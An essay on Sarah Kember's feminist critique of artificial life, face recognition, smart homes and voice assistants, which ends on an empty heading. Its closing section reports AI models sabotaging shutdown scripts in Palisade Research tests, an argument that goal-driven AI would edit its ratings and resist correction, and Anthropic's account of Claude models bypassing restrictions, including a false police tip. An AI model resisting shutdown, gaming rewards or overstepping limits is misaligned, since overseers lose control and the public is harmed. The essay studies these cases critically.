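# Sarah Kember's feminist technoscience and its relation to AI ethics and AI risk

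## Kember's reading of artificial life

Sarah Kember is a writer and Professor of New Technologies of Communications at Goldsmiths, University of London, where she also directs the university's press. Since the late 1990s she has written about what people take for granted when they build, sell or describe digital technology, especially about gender and life itself. Her main books, as listed in Goldsmiths' *Professor Sarah Kember*, are *Virtual Anxiety* (1998), on photography; *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life* (2003); *Life after New Media* (2012, with Joanna Zylinska); *iMedia* (2016), on the gendering of smart objects; and *Furious* (2019, with Caroline Bassett and Kate O'Riordan), on feminism and digital futures. She has also published a novel, written on face recognition, and helped to draft the Principles of Robotics, a set of rules and messages for people who make and use robots. She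 usually works by close reading, looking for the assumptions shared by the makers of scientific papers, press reports, films, software and artworks.

Kember works in feminist technoscience, the study of how gender and power shape science and technology, and vice versa. Cyberfeminism is a related movement in theory and art that began in the 1990s. Its members use digital technology as both a subject and a tool. Kember (2003), in *Evolving feminism in Alife environments*, describes it as partly "a kind of Calamity Jane for the new media", and gives the example of VNS Matrix, a group whose computer-game heroine sabotages a villain named Big Daddy Mainframe. In the 2010s Kember turned to smart media, the networked devices, materials and homes that companies sell as intelligent.

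Kember came to AI through artificial life, earlier than the people who worry about present-day AI, and they mostly use different terms from hers. An audit is a systematic test of a deployed system from outside that compares its results across groups of people. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI governance means the laws, standards and institutions that direct how people build and use AI.

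### Life as it could be

Artificial life, or alife, is the field that tries to simulate or create living behaviour in software, robots or chemistry. The American scientist Christopher Langton coined the term in 1987 and organised the first workshop, according to *Artificial Life* (Risan, 1997), an anthropologist's account of eight months among alife researchers at the University of Sussex. Langton contrasted "life-as-we-know-it", the carbon-based life on Earth, with "life-as-it-could-be", which would include anything that behaves as living things do, whatever its material. Biologists have only the first kind to study, and organisms with a different chemistry are unlikely to be found soon, so Langton proposed making them.

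Alife researchers at Sussex were reacting against symbolic AI, the older approach in which a program holds a description of the world and reasons over it by logical rules. *Practices for a Machine Culture* (Sengers, 1999) gives the example of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, which worked systematically from the statement of a puzzle to its solution. Symbolic programs could play chess, but their designers had great trouble with things people find easy, such as seeing and navigating. The dissenters concluded that intelligence depends on having a body and an environment to live in. They built autonomous agents, which are programs or robots that sense their surroundings and act without step-by-step instruction. In Rodney Brooks's robots, for instance, several loosely connected systems compete to control parts of the body, mostly in response to what the robot senses, and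 this competition produces the robot's behaviour.

Kember interprets this quarrel politically. In *Soul Machine*, a catalogue essay on the artist Marina Núñez, Kember (2002) describes symbolic AI as a Cold War science of command and control, with HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as its emblem. Alife researchers preferred decentralised control and behaviour that builds up from below. Kember follows the historian Paul Edwards in linking the new field to the end of the Cold War, though the dates fit only loosely, since Langton held his workshop two years before the Berlin Wall fell. The contrast matters more than the dates because it gives her a reason to like alife, or at least to expect something from it. Her criticism is largely that alife researchers failed to deliver what they advertised.

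### The argument of the book

Kember's *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life* (2003) treats artificial life both as a scientific discipline and as a way of talking about life that has spread into art, commerce and entertainment. The clearest openly available statements of the argument are *Soul Machine*, Kember's later essay *Creative Evolution?* on the search for life on Mars, and reviews of the book.

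To make life in a computer, a researcher must first define life as something a computer could have. Thomas Ray, whose program Tierra evolves pieces of code as if they were organisms, defined life by self-replication and open-ended evolution, without requiring carbon. Kember calls this a tautology, because the researcher must define life as artificial before creating any. Langton held that life is a kind of behaviour rather than a kind of material. Without the material, only information remains, an idea that Kember traces to molecular biology and its picture of the gene as a code or blueprint.

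Static information is not very lifelike, so programmers need rules by which it changes, and they take these from evolutionary biology. Kember objects to the version they use, which she calls ultra-Darwinism. This is Richard Dawkins's gene-centred theory, in which organisms are vehicles for their genes. One of her examples is Karl Sims's installation *Galápagos* (1997), in which visitors choose among animated forms on a bank of computers, and the chosen forms survive, mate and mutate. The digital genes influence the body on the screen, but the body does not influence the genes. Kember argues that genes in a living cell act in relation to other genes and to the cell around them, whereas Sims's forms have no such surroundings.

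The programmer builds a particular theory of evolution into the programs at the start. When the programs then do lifelike things, people are tempted to treat the result as a finding about nature, and the theory looks like a fact. Kember criticizes Sims's *Galápagos* for repeating Darwinian evolution without questioning it. If the borrowed biology includes assumptions about sex, heredity or competition, those will look natural as well. This helps explain why Kember devotes some twenty pages of *Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life* to sociobiology, eugenics and evolutionary psychology before the chapter on alife.

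Kember has two candidates for the position of creator. In *Creative Evolution?* it is mostly evolution itself, with natural selection in the role that believers once gave to God. In the book's chapter on computer games it seems to be the programmer, judging by section headings such as "The Creation part 1: making worlds" and "The Creation part 2: making life". These are different criticisms, since evolution is supposed to need no designer. Kember connects them by arguing that alife programmers have particular outcomes in mind, however open-ended their programs sound. Ray wanted to repeat the origin of biological diversity, and Dawkins, in an earlier program, wanted to re-evolve the segmented body. So these programs rerun life as we know it at higher speed instead of exploring life as it could be.

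Some philosophers whom Kember otherwise draws on disagree. Elizabeth Grosz holds that information can change in unforeseen ways just as matter can, and that alife does offer "direction without destination". Kember answers that the field has produced "absolutely nothing new". Her argument is weaker here, because whether a program produces anything its author did not put there depends partly on what the program does. Finding out requires running it many times and agreeing on what counts as new. Kember argues from definitions and from a few programs and artworks, and she grants that these examples do not cover their fields.

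### Creatures and the Norns

The book's extended example is Creatures, a computer game of 1996 by the British programmer Steve Grand. The player looks after small furry animals named Norns on a disk-shaped world, Albia. The player feeds them, teaches them words, protects them and breeds them. The children's encyclopedia entry KidzSearch's *Creatures (artificial life series)* describes it as one of the first commercial products to combine genetics, biochemistry and neural-network brains in artificial animals. (A neural network is a program loosely modelled on connected nerve cells, which can learn.)

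Every part of Kember's argument has a counterpart in the game. The definition of life comes from Grand, who told *New Scientist* in 2000 that the Norns reproduce themselves and have a metabolism, "so I am happy to call them alive" (quoted in Stanford University's *Creatures*). A programmer can meet those two criteria. The artist Simon Penny calls the view that such programs are alive "hard" alife, while supporters of "soft" alife claim only that programs simulate some qualities of living things. Grand had been less solemn in 1997, when he described Creatures as a "frivolous but popular piece of entertainment software".

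The software encodes biology as digital genes, which Norns pass on when they breed. Players experience the result as an animal rather than a set of rules. In *The AI of Creatures*, an admiring account by a programmer, Zucconi (2020) calls the game the closest possible experience to having a pet and credits the simulated ecosystem with producing behaviour that nobody scripted. Grand took the role of creator himself and regards his job as that of a "Digital God", according to *Steve Grand*, a fan-written page on Creatures Wiki.

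Grand's company, CyberLife, had plans well beyond toys. Times Higher Education reported that the company's game had sold 600,000 copies and that its producer, Toby Simpson, hoped for a machine with human-level intelligence by 2020. CyberLife also sponsored a conference in Cambridge where Langton and Dawkins spoke. This is good evidence for Kember's view that alife as a science cannot be separated from alife as a product, because the same few people were doing both.

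The game's effect on its players is harder to establish. According to h2g2's *The "Creatures" Computer Game and Artificial Life*, CyberLife polled 800 people through its website before releasing the sequel in 1998, found that 52% were male and 48% female, and called the game "gender-neutral" on that basis. This was a poor inference, because the respondents chose themselves and a count of who plays doesn't show what the designers assumed about sex and reproduction. A close reader can establish how Grand defined life and which theory of heredity he borrowed, since he wrote both down, but not whether a twelve-year-old who bred Norns for a year came to think of living things as code or treated a real pet any differently. To find out, someone would have to study the players and ideally compare them with children who never had the game.

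### Dialogue, and two programs

Despite her criticisms of alife, Kember asks feminists for "dialogue rather than dismissal". Part of her reason is defensive. Biology was gaining authority, and in her view its practitioners had begun absorbing social questions instead of ignoring them, so feminists who walked away would leave the field to them. She also sees a contradiction in alife that critics can work with. Its researchers treat life as calculable, yet they fill their worlds with autonomous, self-organising entities that are meant to exceed calculation. Finally, she takes seriously the feminist theorist Donna Haraway's warning about critics who stand with a hand on the hip, wagging a finger at science.

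Kuni's (2004) German-language review, *Wirklich wie im wirklichen Leben*, welcomes the book as a toolbox but argues that by concentrating on alife, feminists may further raise the standing of biological explanations and even reinforce the old gender hierarchies that underlie the opposition of "artificial" and "life". This worry is fair, and the reply to it depends on whether dialogue can change what engineers build. If dialogue only produces more commentary, Kuni is probably right. Kuni also notes that Kember never quite explains what she means by cyberfeminism.

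Two programs that Kember discusses near the end of the book suggest that it can. Philip Agre and David Chapman built the earlier one, Pengi, at MIT in the 1980s, drawing partly on anthropology. Lucy Suchman had studied AI researchers and noticed that their idea of planning, in which an agent works out a series of actions before taking any, drew on largely Western notions of how people find a route. With Micronesian practice in mind, she proposed "situated action", in which behaviour arises moment by moment from the situation. Agre and Chapman took up this idea as engineers, writing that an agent "must lead a life, not solve problems".

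The program Pengi plays a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. A symbolic program would typically give each block and bee a name and a position, then search for a plan. Pengi represents things by their relevance to what it is doing at that moment, such as "the block in front of me" or "the bee that is chasing me". Agre and Chapman called this deictic representation, after words like "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on who is speaking and where. Pengi doesn't need a complete map or a long plan because it keeps checking the state of the game. Agre later turned the approach into a method, which Sengers sets out in three steps: find the metaphor beneath a technical field, think of its opposite, and build something based on that opposite.

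The computer scientist Phoebe Sengers built the Expressivator to address a fault in alternative AI. Designers tend to build an agent out of separate behaviours, and the agent then jumps from one to another with no visible reason. Sengers (2004), in *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents*, calls the effect fragmented, lifeless and incomprehensible. Sengers (1998) redefined the agent as a form of communication between its designer and the people watching it, rather than tidying up the code as an engineer naturally would. On this view, the agent's behaviour needs to appear coherent to viewers. Because people make sense of one another through stories, the Expressivator uses behavioural transitions, short passages that connect one action to the next and give the viewer a cue. For example, a creature that simply stops exploring and bolts looks broken, but it looks frightened if it first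 halts and stares at something.

In both cases an idea from the humanities or social sciences changed the design of a working program. Most cultural critics of technology cannot point to a similar result. But Agre, Chapman and Sengers were all trained in AI and could write the code themselves, so their success is weak evidence of what a critic without that training could achieve. Neither program is about gender, but both show that a program can still run when one technical assumption is replaced with another, which is the least a feminist engineer would need.

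### Risk as a way of working

Kember places these programs directly after a section headed "Risk", a term she takes from the philosophers Isabelle Stengers and Rosi Braidotti. In this sense, researchers take a risk when they let their own concepts come into question, which is different from the chance of an accident. A critic who judges alife from a safe distance risks nothing, and neither does a scientist who treats the critic as a nuisance. When both take the risk, the line between the researcher and what is being studied may also shift. Agre similarly asked AI researchers to keep their own concepts and methods open to challenge as they worked.

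In *Creative Evolution?* Kember connects this with Haraway's "affinity" and with the physicist and theorist Karen Barad's "intra-action". Intra-action is a relation that helps to make the things in it what they are, whereas interaction takes place between things that already exist separately. In Kember's case, meeting biology would change feminism and, with luck, biology too. She offers no test for telling a fruitful risk from a mere concession, which is awkward because Kuni's fear is of conceding too much.

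Taking this kind of risk also requires access to the discussion. The communication scholar Radhika Gajjala raises this problem in *Sarah Kember (2003) Cyberfeminism and Artificial Life*, a largely favourable review. She asks whether the young women who make chips in assembly plants on the Mexican border, or rural women in India and South Africa, can acquire the literacy that Kember's project demands. If they cannot, engagement with alife becomes an elite enterprise, and Gajjala finds the book's enthusiasm for the radical potential of AI and alife "troubling" for that reason. The objection has force because Kember describes her programme as working from the bottom up.

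Gajjala finds some of the answer in the book. Kember states in the preface that her subject is identities within the global information network, so she excludes people outside it by design. In the second chapter she traces evolutionary thought into social Darwinism and the colonial missions of the nineteenth century, and so describes how science helped erase the people whose absence Gajjala notes, but this explanation does not bring them into the book. The later essay adds a partial reply from Barad, that information never moves freely and is held back partly by "who does and who does not have access to it", though Kember left it to others to find out who those people were.

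## Gender in face recognition, smart homes and voice assistants

After her work on artificial life, Kember made two claims about products that people already encountered in airports, phones and kitchens. She argued that face-recognition software learns to sort people by sex and so strengthens a division it appears only to detect. She also argued that companies advertising smart homes present an old division of housework among new materials. Researchers have since gathered a good deal of evidence on the first claim, but less on the second.

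### From a face to a template

In *Gender Estimation in Face Recognition Technology*, Kember (2013) describes how the software processes a photograph. The system first finds the face, then normalises the image by adjusting its size, lighting and pose to a standard. Normalisation corrects only slight variations, so the picture must already resemble a formal portrait or a mug shot. Finally, the system turns the face into a biometric template, a simplified mathematical description that it can compare with others in a database. The template must keep enough detail to tell people apart, or two people will end up as "biometric doubles".

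One way to make a template is the eigenface method, which Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland described in 1991. A program takes a set of photographs, computes the average face, and finds the main ways in which the photographs differ from it. Each of these can be displayed as a blurry face of its own, an eigenface. The program then describes any new face as a weighted sum:

face ≈ average face + w₁ × eigenface₁ + w₂ × eigenface₂ + …

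The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the template. To recognise someone, the program compares these few numbers with those it has stored for known people.

Sorting by sex also needs a set of example faces that somebody has labelled male or female. The program adjusts itself until its answers agree with the labels as often as possible. Koray Balci and Volkan Atalay did this in 2002 by feeding eigenface weights into a small neural network, and wrote that the same algorithms would work for race or age "without any modification". They also pruned the network, deleting connections that contributed little and retraining it after each round. Accuracy dropped after the eighth round, but only by a few percentage points.

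Kember says a system that classifies faces by gender "learns to discriminate", meaning both that it distinguishes between people and that it treats them unequally. To tell male faces from female ones, the program must treat the two groups as fixed and separate. Kember thinks faces are more ambiguous, and cites a study by Baback Moghaddam and Ming-Hsuan Yang in which the faces nearest the boundary between male and female looked alike and androgynous. She argues that the software helps create the categories it is meant to detect, and that it does so for people with practical uses in mind. Moghaddam and Yang, for example, suggested using it to restrict access to certain areas by gender and to count the women who enter a shop.

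She also argues that the standard face has a history. Her longer article, *Face Recognition and the Emergence of Smart Photography* (2014), goes back to Alphonse Bertillon, who took eleven bodily measurements of each criminal for the French police and organised his files around the idea of an average man. In the 1970s Jacques Penry's PhotoFIT kit offered a supposedly universal face that came from a young white man. Kember says the young white man is still the default subject of face recognition.

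Kember's reading of pruning is the weakest part of her argument. She takes it to delete the connections between groups, separating male from female, and she proposes a "connecting algorithm" that would add connections instead. But Balci and Atalay deleted links inside a neural network, not links between women and men, and a network with more of these links would still give one of two answers. To get the ambiguous faces Kember wants, a programmer would have to change the labels or the permitted answers. She concedes that rewriting software could only be a start, and the 2014 article ends with a better question, "who classifies, how, when and why?"

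### Unequal errors

A sex classifier may make more errors for some groups than for others. Offering only two categories may also be wrong, however accurate the classifier is. Kember is mostly concerned with the use of two categories, though she also noticed a report of higher error rates for women. Auditors began with error rates, which are easier to measure.

The best-known audit is by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. They suspected that the usual test sets hid the problem, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. So they built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries chosen for skin tone and for their high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist settled the skin-type labels. Three annotators assigned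 gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through commercial classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with these error rates:

| Classifier | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
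| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would strictly be the share of "female" labels that are wrong. The totals only add up if it is the share of women whom the classifier labelled as men, which is how most people read it.)

Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, so any of the systems would have looked respectable if its company had published only that figure. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for at least 61% of the errors.

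Buolamwini and Gebru used the South African portraits to check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained the errors. These portraits were sharp and evenly lit and covered the widest range of skin types, but error rates for darker-skinned women were still 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%. Dark skin may not be the only cause, since some facial shapes or ways of displaying gender could also have been rare in the training data, which the companies did not disclose.

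These results fit Kember's remark about the young white male default fairly well, though Face++ did marginally better on darker-skinned men. They don't confirm her account of the mechanism. IBM and Face++ described their products as deep learning, in which a network finds its own features instead of using eigenfaces. Much of the technical detail in Kember's articles was therefore already out of date, although the two labels were still in use.

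Publicity had some effect. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators, reports a follow-up study that found the companies named in *Gender Shades* had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. So at least part of the inequality was a fault that engineers could fix once someone had measured it.

They have not fixed it everywhere. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used classifiers on 26,400 faces made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, half with an older version and half with a newer one. Each prompt named a race and a gender, and most added a trait such as "happy" or "unintelligent". On the older version's faces with no added trait, DeepFace correctly labelled 99.6% of the men but only 51.1% of the women, which is close to chance. InsightFace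 scored 87.5% for men and 80.9% for women, and FairFace 98.9% and 96.8%. On the newer faces, FairFace scored 100% for men and 99.8% for women, while DeepFace still had a gap of more than 23 points.

The added traits made gender classification much less accurate for women. Among the newer faces, DeepFace recognised only 9.7% of "unhappy" women as women, and InsightFace 12.3%. InsightFace's figure for "unhappy" Black women was 1.0%.

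The faces were generated by AI, which complicates the result. The word in the prompt counted as the correct answer, but a generator asked for an unhappy woman may draw someone who looks like a man. Still, FairFace labelled at least 88.7% of the women correctly for every trait on the same newer images, so the other two classifiers probably caused most of the errors. FairFace's performance is also the best evidence that large gaps are avoidable, though a developer who picks DeepFace today still gets them.

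Matching one photograph of a face against another is a different task from guessing sex, and errors can have worse consequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests matching software regularly. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that demographic disparities have persisted while the ranking of the best systems has changed. In Britain, CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) gives a false positive rate (matches to the wrong person) of 9.9% for Black women. This is the highest figure it cites from the research behind a Metropolitan Police pilot of face recognition on officers' phones. CaraComp sells face-comparison software and is reporting the figure second-hand, so the figure deserves some caution.

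### Only two answers

Suppose an auditor tests a gender classifier on 1,000 faces belonging to 490 women, 490 men and 20 people who are neither. The classifier mislabels 49 women and 49 men, or 10% of each group. An auditor who compares only women with men will find no gap and may call the system fair. But the classifier has also mislabelled all 20 of the others, because its only labels are "woman" and "man". If engineers then remove every error on women and men, accuracy rises to 98%, but the classifier still mislabels the same 20 people.

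More training photographs can't fix this if every photograph carries one of two labels. Most audits can't detect it either, because they check the answers against the same two labels. Buolamwini and Gebru called the companies' scheme a "reductionist view of gender" but used it because the products did. They also noted that no company had documented whether its classifier was supposed to detect gender identity or biological sex. Doh and colleagues list binary gender among the limits of their own study.

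*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites a 2019 study in which Morgan Scheuerman and colleagues found that commercial facial analysis services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary genders at all. *Fairness through Feedback* argues that gender is a matter of self-identification, and that proposed fixes have mostly ignored the relationship between the system and the person it labels. This argument is close to Kember's question about who classifies.

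The two objections can also conflict. Someone troubled by unequal errors will want a more accurate classifier, but for Kember a more accurate one may be worse, because it would be better at counting women at a shop door or keeping them out of a room. She doesn't oppose classification as such, which she regards as something humans do all the time. But her objection can be met by no longer offering the gender label, a remedy no one would infer from accuracy figures. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would do this, retiring gender from the attributes its face service inferred.

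### Janet's kitchen

Kember's evidence about homes consists mainly of promotional films. The re:publica conference's announcement of her 2015 talk in Berlin describes one that Microsoft made for its prototype home of the future. In it, "Janet" bakes bread in the kitchen with the help of a smart cooking surface, while her husband listens to music on an elaborate hi-fi with his feet on the living-room table.

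In *iMedia* Kember also discusses films by the glass manufacturer Corning, in which nearly every surface of the house is a screen. Younes Saramifar, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, describes a scene in which a woman reads her work schedule on a sheet of display glass while cooking on an appliance made of the same material. The woman now has an office job but still makes the meal, which Kember calls a "re-traditionalization of the gender role". Another review, *Smart writing*, notes that the characters in such films are bland and only vaguely marked as male or female, which makes the traditional arrangement easier to overlook.

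In the chapter abstract for *iMedia Manifesto Part I* (2016), Kember describes glass as a figure of "feminine and feminized labor", with Cinderella and her slipper in mind. Glass works constantly, people look straight through it, and advertisers present it as making everything equally clear to everyone. She objects that something seemingly neutral can hide who is doing the work.

The film shows Janet baking, which makes Kember's reading of it hard to dispute. It is unclear how typical the film is, because Kember chose her examples and did not count. A researcher could record who cooks, cleans and relaxes in every smart-home advertisement from a given year, then compare the totals with those from advertisements for ordinary kitchens. The advertisers' motive is also unclear. The re:publica announcement suggests that familiar roles may calm people's fear of unfamiliar technology. If so, the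 advertisers were being timid and not trying to encourage a return to traditional roles, though the effect on viewers might be the same.

Saramifar finds Kember's critique "more radical than is required". One of his examples is her treatment of Fundawear, underwear from the condom maker Durex that lets someone else stimulate the wearer through a phone app. Kember considers it sexist, and Saramifar objects that she leaves no room for a woman who enjoys it. His objection is a good one, for the same reason as with the players of Creatures.

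Kember responds to the films by rewriting them. Between the essays in *iMedia* she places chapters of a novel about Janet Smart, a working mother based on the women in the advertisements. Gotkin's *Review of iMedia* retells an episode in which Janet struggles to control a household system by voice because her five-year-old daughter has named it "fart". In a passage copied into the reading notes *Kember 2016*, Kember admits that parody and irony can "reinforce as much as subvert sexism and misogyny".

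### Assistants with women's voices

While Kember was writing about Janet, companies were selling assistants that answered household requests in a woman's voice. UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could* took its title from a reply Apple's Siri once gave to a sexual insult. The report argued that when assistants are female by default and are always obliging, and coy when abused, users learn to expect the same behaviour from women. It urged companies to stop making assistants female by default and to program them to discourage insults.

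Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy widened the argument in their 2020 book *The Smart Wife*. They say the industry is replacing the idealised 1950s housewife with devices that clean, soothe and organise without complaint. The housewife Kember found in the advertisement stood next to the technology, whereas in *The Smart Wife* the technology has taken over her job, voice and manner. Strengers and Kennedy want to redesign the devices rather than abolish them, which is similar to Kember's preference for engagement over dismissal.

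In 1997, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green ran an early experiment on whether a computer's voice changes how people behave. The 40 participants knew they were talking to computers, which differed only in having a male or female voice. Participants gave more weight to praise from the male voice. They also rated the female-voiced computer a better teacher about love and relationships, and the male-voiced one a better teacher about computers.

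Later results are more mixed. In a 2021 online study of 234 people, Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues varied the gender and pitch of assistants' voices and included one voice of ambiguous gender. Listeners attributed stereotyped traits to the voices, but they did not trust the ambiguous voice significantly more or less than the gendered ones. This result is useful to a company that fears losing customers if it gives up a feminine voice, though it doesn't prove that trust is exactly equal.

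In a 2024 study, Amama Mahmood and Chien-Ming Huang observed how 40 people behaved with a voice assistant that made mistakes and then either apologised or offered compensation. Men preferred an apologetic feminine assistant to an apologetic masculine one. Men also interrupted the assistant more than women did, whatever gender they perceived in its voice. With so few participants, the study was unlikely to detect anything but a large difference between voices.

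In a 2025 experiment that used written labels instead of voices, Sepideh Bazazi, Jurgis Karpus and Taha Yasseri had 402 people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or profit by betraying the other. The partners were labelled as humans or AI bots, and as male, female, non-binary or gender-neutral. Players tended to exploit female-labelled bots, and to distrust male-labelled ones, more than they did humans with the same labels. This is probably the closest of the four to UNESCO's worry, since people took advantage of a machine partly according to its supposed gender.

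The four experiments show that people sometimes bring ideas about gender to machines. None tested UNESCO's claim that people who deal with a feminine machine go on to treat women differently. That claim is plausible, particularly for children who grow up giving orders to a speaker at home, but a single session in a laboratory or online could not establish it. Establishing it would take months of use in real homes, with voices assigned at random and a measure of how users treat women at the end.

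Companies changed their products without waiting for such evidence. Apple replaced Siri's blushing reply with a flat one in 2019, and from 2021 asked English-speaking users to choose a voice during setup instead of giving them a female one by default. Google began labelling its assistant's voices by colour and assigning new users one of two at random. Amazon added a masculine voice for Alexa in 2021 but kept the feminine one as the default. These changes address UNESCO's complaint about defaults better than Kember's about Janet, because Janet would still do the baking if her kitchen's assistant had a male voice.

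## Human extinction and who speaks for humanity

The makers of the smart-home films were predicting a house they hoped to sell. Kember's objections to the films are part of her wider criticism of predictions about technology, in which she examines who describes the future and who appears in it. People who think AI could cause human extinction make much larger predictions, so her criticism should apply to them too.

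Kember appears never to have written about extinction risk from AI. Goldsmiths' list of her publications runs to 2024 and includes no title on the subject. The latest, *Householding* (Kember, 2024), is about academic publishing. Any comparison between her views and those of people who fear extinction must therefore be inferred from her work on other subjects.

### Predictions without authors

In *iMedia*, Kember quotes a story by Eric Schmidt and Jared Cohen of Google about a morning in the near future. An automated closet fetches a clean suit, robots await approval for the day's chores, and a computer detects that the coffee is running out. Schmidt and Cohen call the resident only "you", and Kember calls this figure a "neutralized citizen". Much of this equipment did not exist yet. In the preface, Kember borrows the phrase "smoke and mirrors", programmers' term for a demonstration of unfinished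 software.

She finds the same fault in object-oriented ontology, a school of philosophy whose supporters want to describe objects in their own right rather than as people use or perceive them. Graham Harman complains that philosophers have left the collision of rocks and wood to physicists. Ian Bogost asks what it is like to be a computer, and favours lists because they seem to present things without a storyteller. Kember replies that someone always writes the list. Her best example is Bogost's own conference website, which generated images automatically and showed the dean of a women's college a picture of a woman in a bunny suit. Bogost rewrote the algorithm, then wondered whether the change would exclude women and girls from "the realm of being".

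This argument works well for lists but is weaker when applied to physical threats such as asteroids. A forecast that an asteroid will hit the Earth also has an author, and it may still be right. *Smart writing* condenses Kember's objection into the question "who writes?", which is useful for finding out what a forecaster has left out but cannot by itself show that the forecast is false.

In *Furious* (2020, though Goldsmiths dates it to 2019), Bassett, Kember and O’Riordan apply this question to the future. They say that technology companies present their plans as "inevitable developments", and that such predictions help bring about what they describe. They call this "a snapped shut circle". They also accuse theorists who write about a world after humanity of a "sleight of hand", because a human being is still describing that world and deciding what matters in it. They deny that theirs is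 "an anti-computing thesis".

Bassett and colleagues complain that people who predict the end of work lack ambition, because they tend to take the division between jobs and housework for granted and ask only which tasks machines will do. In the first chapter, Bassett and colleagues compare the kitchen of the future that Monsanto imagined in the 1950s with Microsoft's recent one. Glass has replaced the melamine, but in both kitchens a woman is expected to do the cooking.

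The book's chapter on extinction is about the Anthropocene (the proposed name for a period in which human activity dominates the Earth's environment), not AI. The authors object to stories in which "technological man" plays the hero of his own extinction, and add that "there never was a technological woman". They also reject the "false universality" of saying that we are all doomed, because environmental disaster traps some people more than others. They propose moving from the usual protagonist's point of view to those of the people it leaves out. Kember had already written about survival in an environmental setting in *After the Anthropocene* (Kember, 2017), an essay on photography and future environments.

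### The case for extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give perhaps the bluntest recent version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers create a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that nobody really chooses the goals that result. For example, a customer-service system trained on customers' ratings might come to pursue either customer satisfaction or high ratings. Its behaviour would look the same either way until it found a way to edit the ratings.

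A system with almost any goal has a reason to resist correction. One that pursues high ratings will get fewer if somebody switches it off or retrains it. Money, computers and influence would also help it, as they help with most goals. If it can plan much better than the people supervising it, they may not be able to stop it, and it could kill them simply by taking resources they need to live. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first serious failure here may kill everyone.

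In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI models would interfere with being switched off. They gave the models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when it was told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the models had also been told to finish the problems. When they changed the instructions to say that shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped sabotaging it. Palisade later found other models that sometimes interfered despite explicit orders not to.

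Ambiguity is probably the better explanation of the o3 result, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because o3 still behaved as if an unfinished task was a reason to stay switched on. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that machines have such a reason, not that they have a survival instinct.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases outside such staged tests in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip went to spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a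 false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These cases are good evidence that a model can overstep its limits during ordinary work, but much weaker evidence about whether it could defeat people trying to stop it, since Anthropic was able to cut the connection.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10%, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, he considers current models low-risk but fears that AI could improve itself repeatedly until it became superintelligent, and says that Anthropic has not found a way to align such a system.

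Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds the condition "without proper safeguards". If safeguards have an even chance of working, and they remove the danger when they work, a 10% risk without them is a 5% risk overall. The 10% figure is one well-informed person's judgement, since there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

### Goals without life

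Kember's objection to alife researchers' definitions does not apply to the argument that AI threatens human extinction, because that argument does not depend on any definition of life. Yudkowsky and Soares only need AI to have goals in the sense that it selects actions that tend to produce a certain result. A chess program has goals in this sense when it protects its queen, though nobody thinks it is alive or afraid. The dispute between "hard" and "soft" alife therefore makes no difference to the argument, since a program that only simulates planning can still send a real tip to the police.

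Her criticism of programmers who treat a borrowed theory of evolution as fact is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with natural selection, which favoured people who had children but produced people who invented contraception. The comparison is doubtful because natural selection has no supervisor, whereas developers can test a model, change its training and try again.

Without the analogy, the evidence supports the weaker claim that some systems pursue unintended goals under some conditions. That is still worrying when companies run millions of copies of the same model. But it falls well short of the claim in the book's title, and readers who find the analogy unconvincing should probably give extinction a lower probability than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

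Asking "who writes?" also helps in interpreting the experiments. Researchers wrote the scenario in which o3 sabotaged the shutdown program, and words like "sabotage" and "resist" make the model sound like a character in a story. Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the wording, roughly as a literary critic would, but unlike most critics they could also change a sentence and rerun the scenario.

### The forecasters' interests

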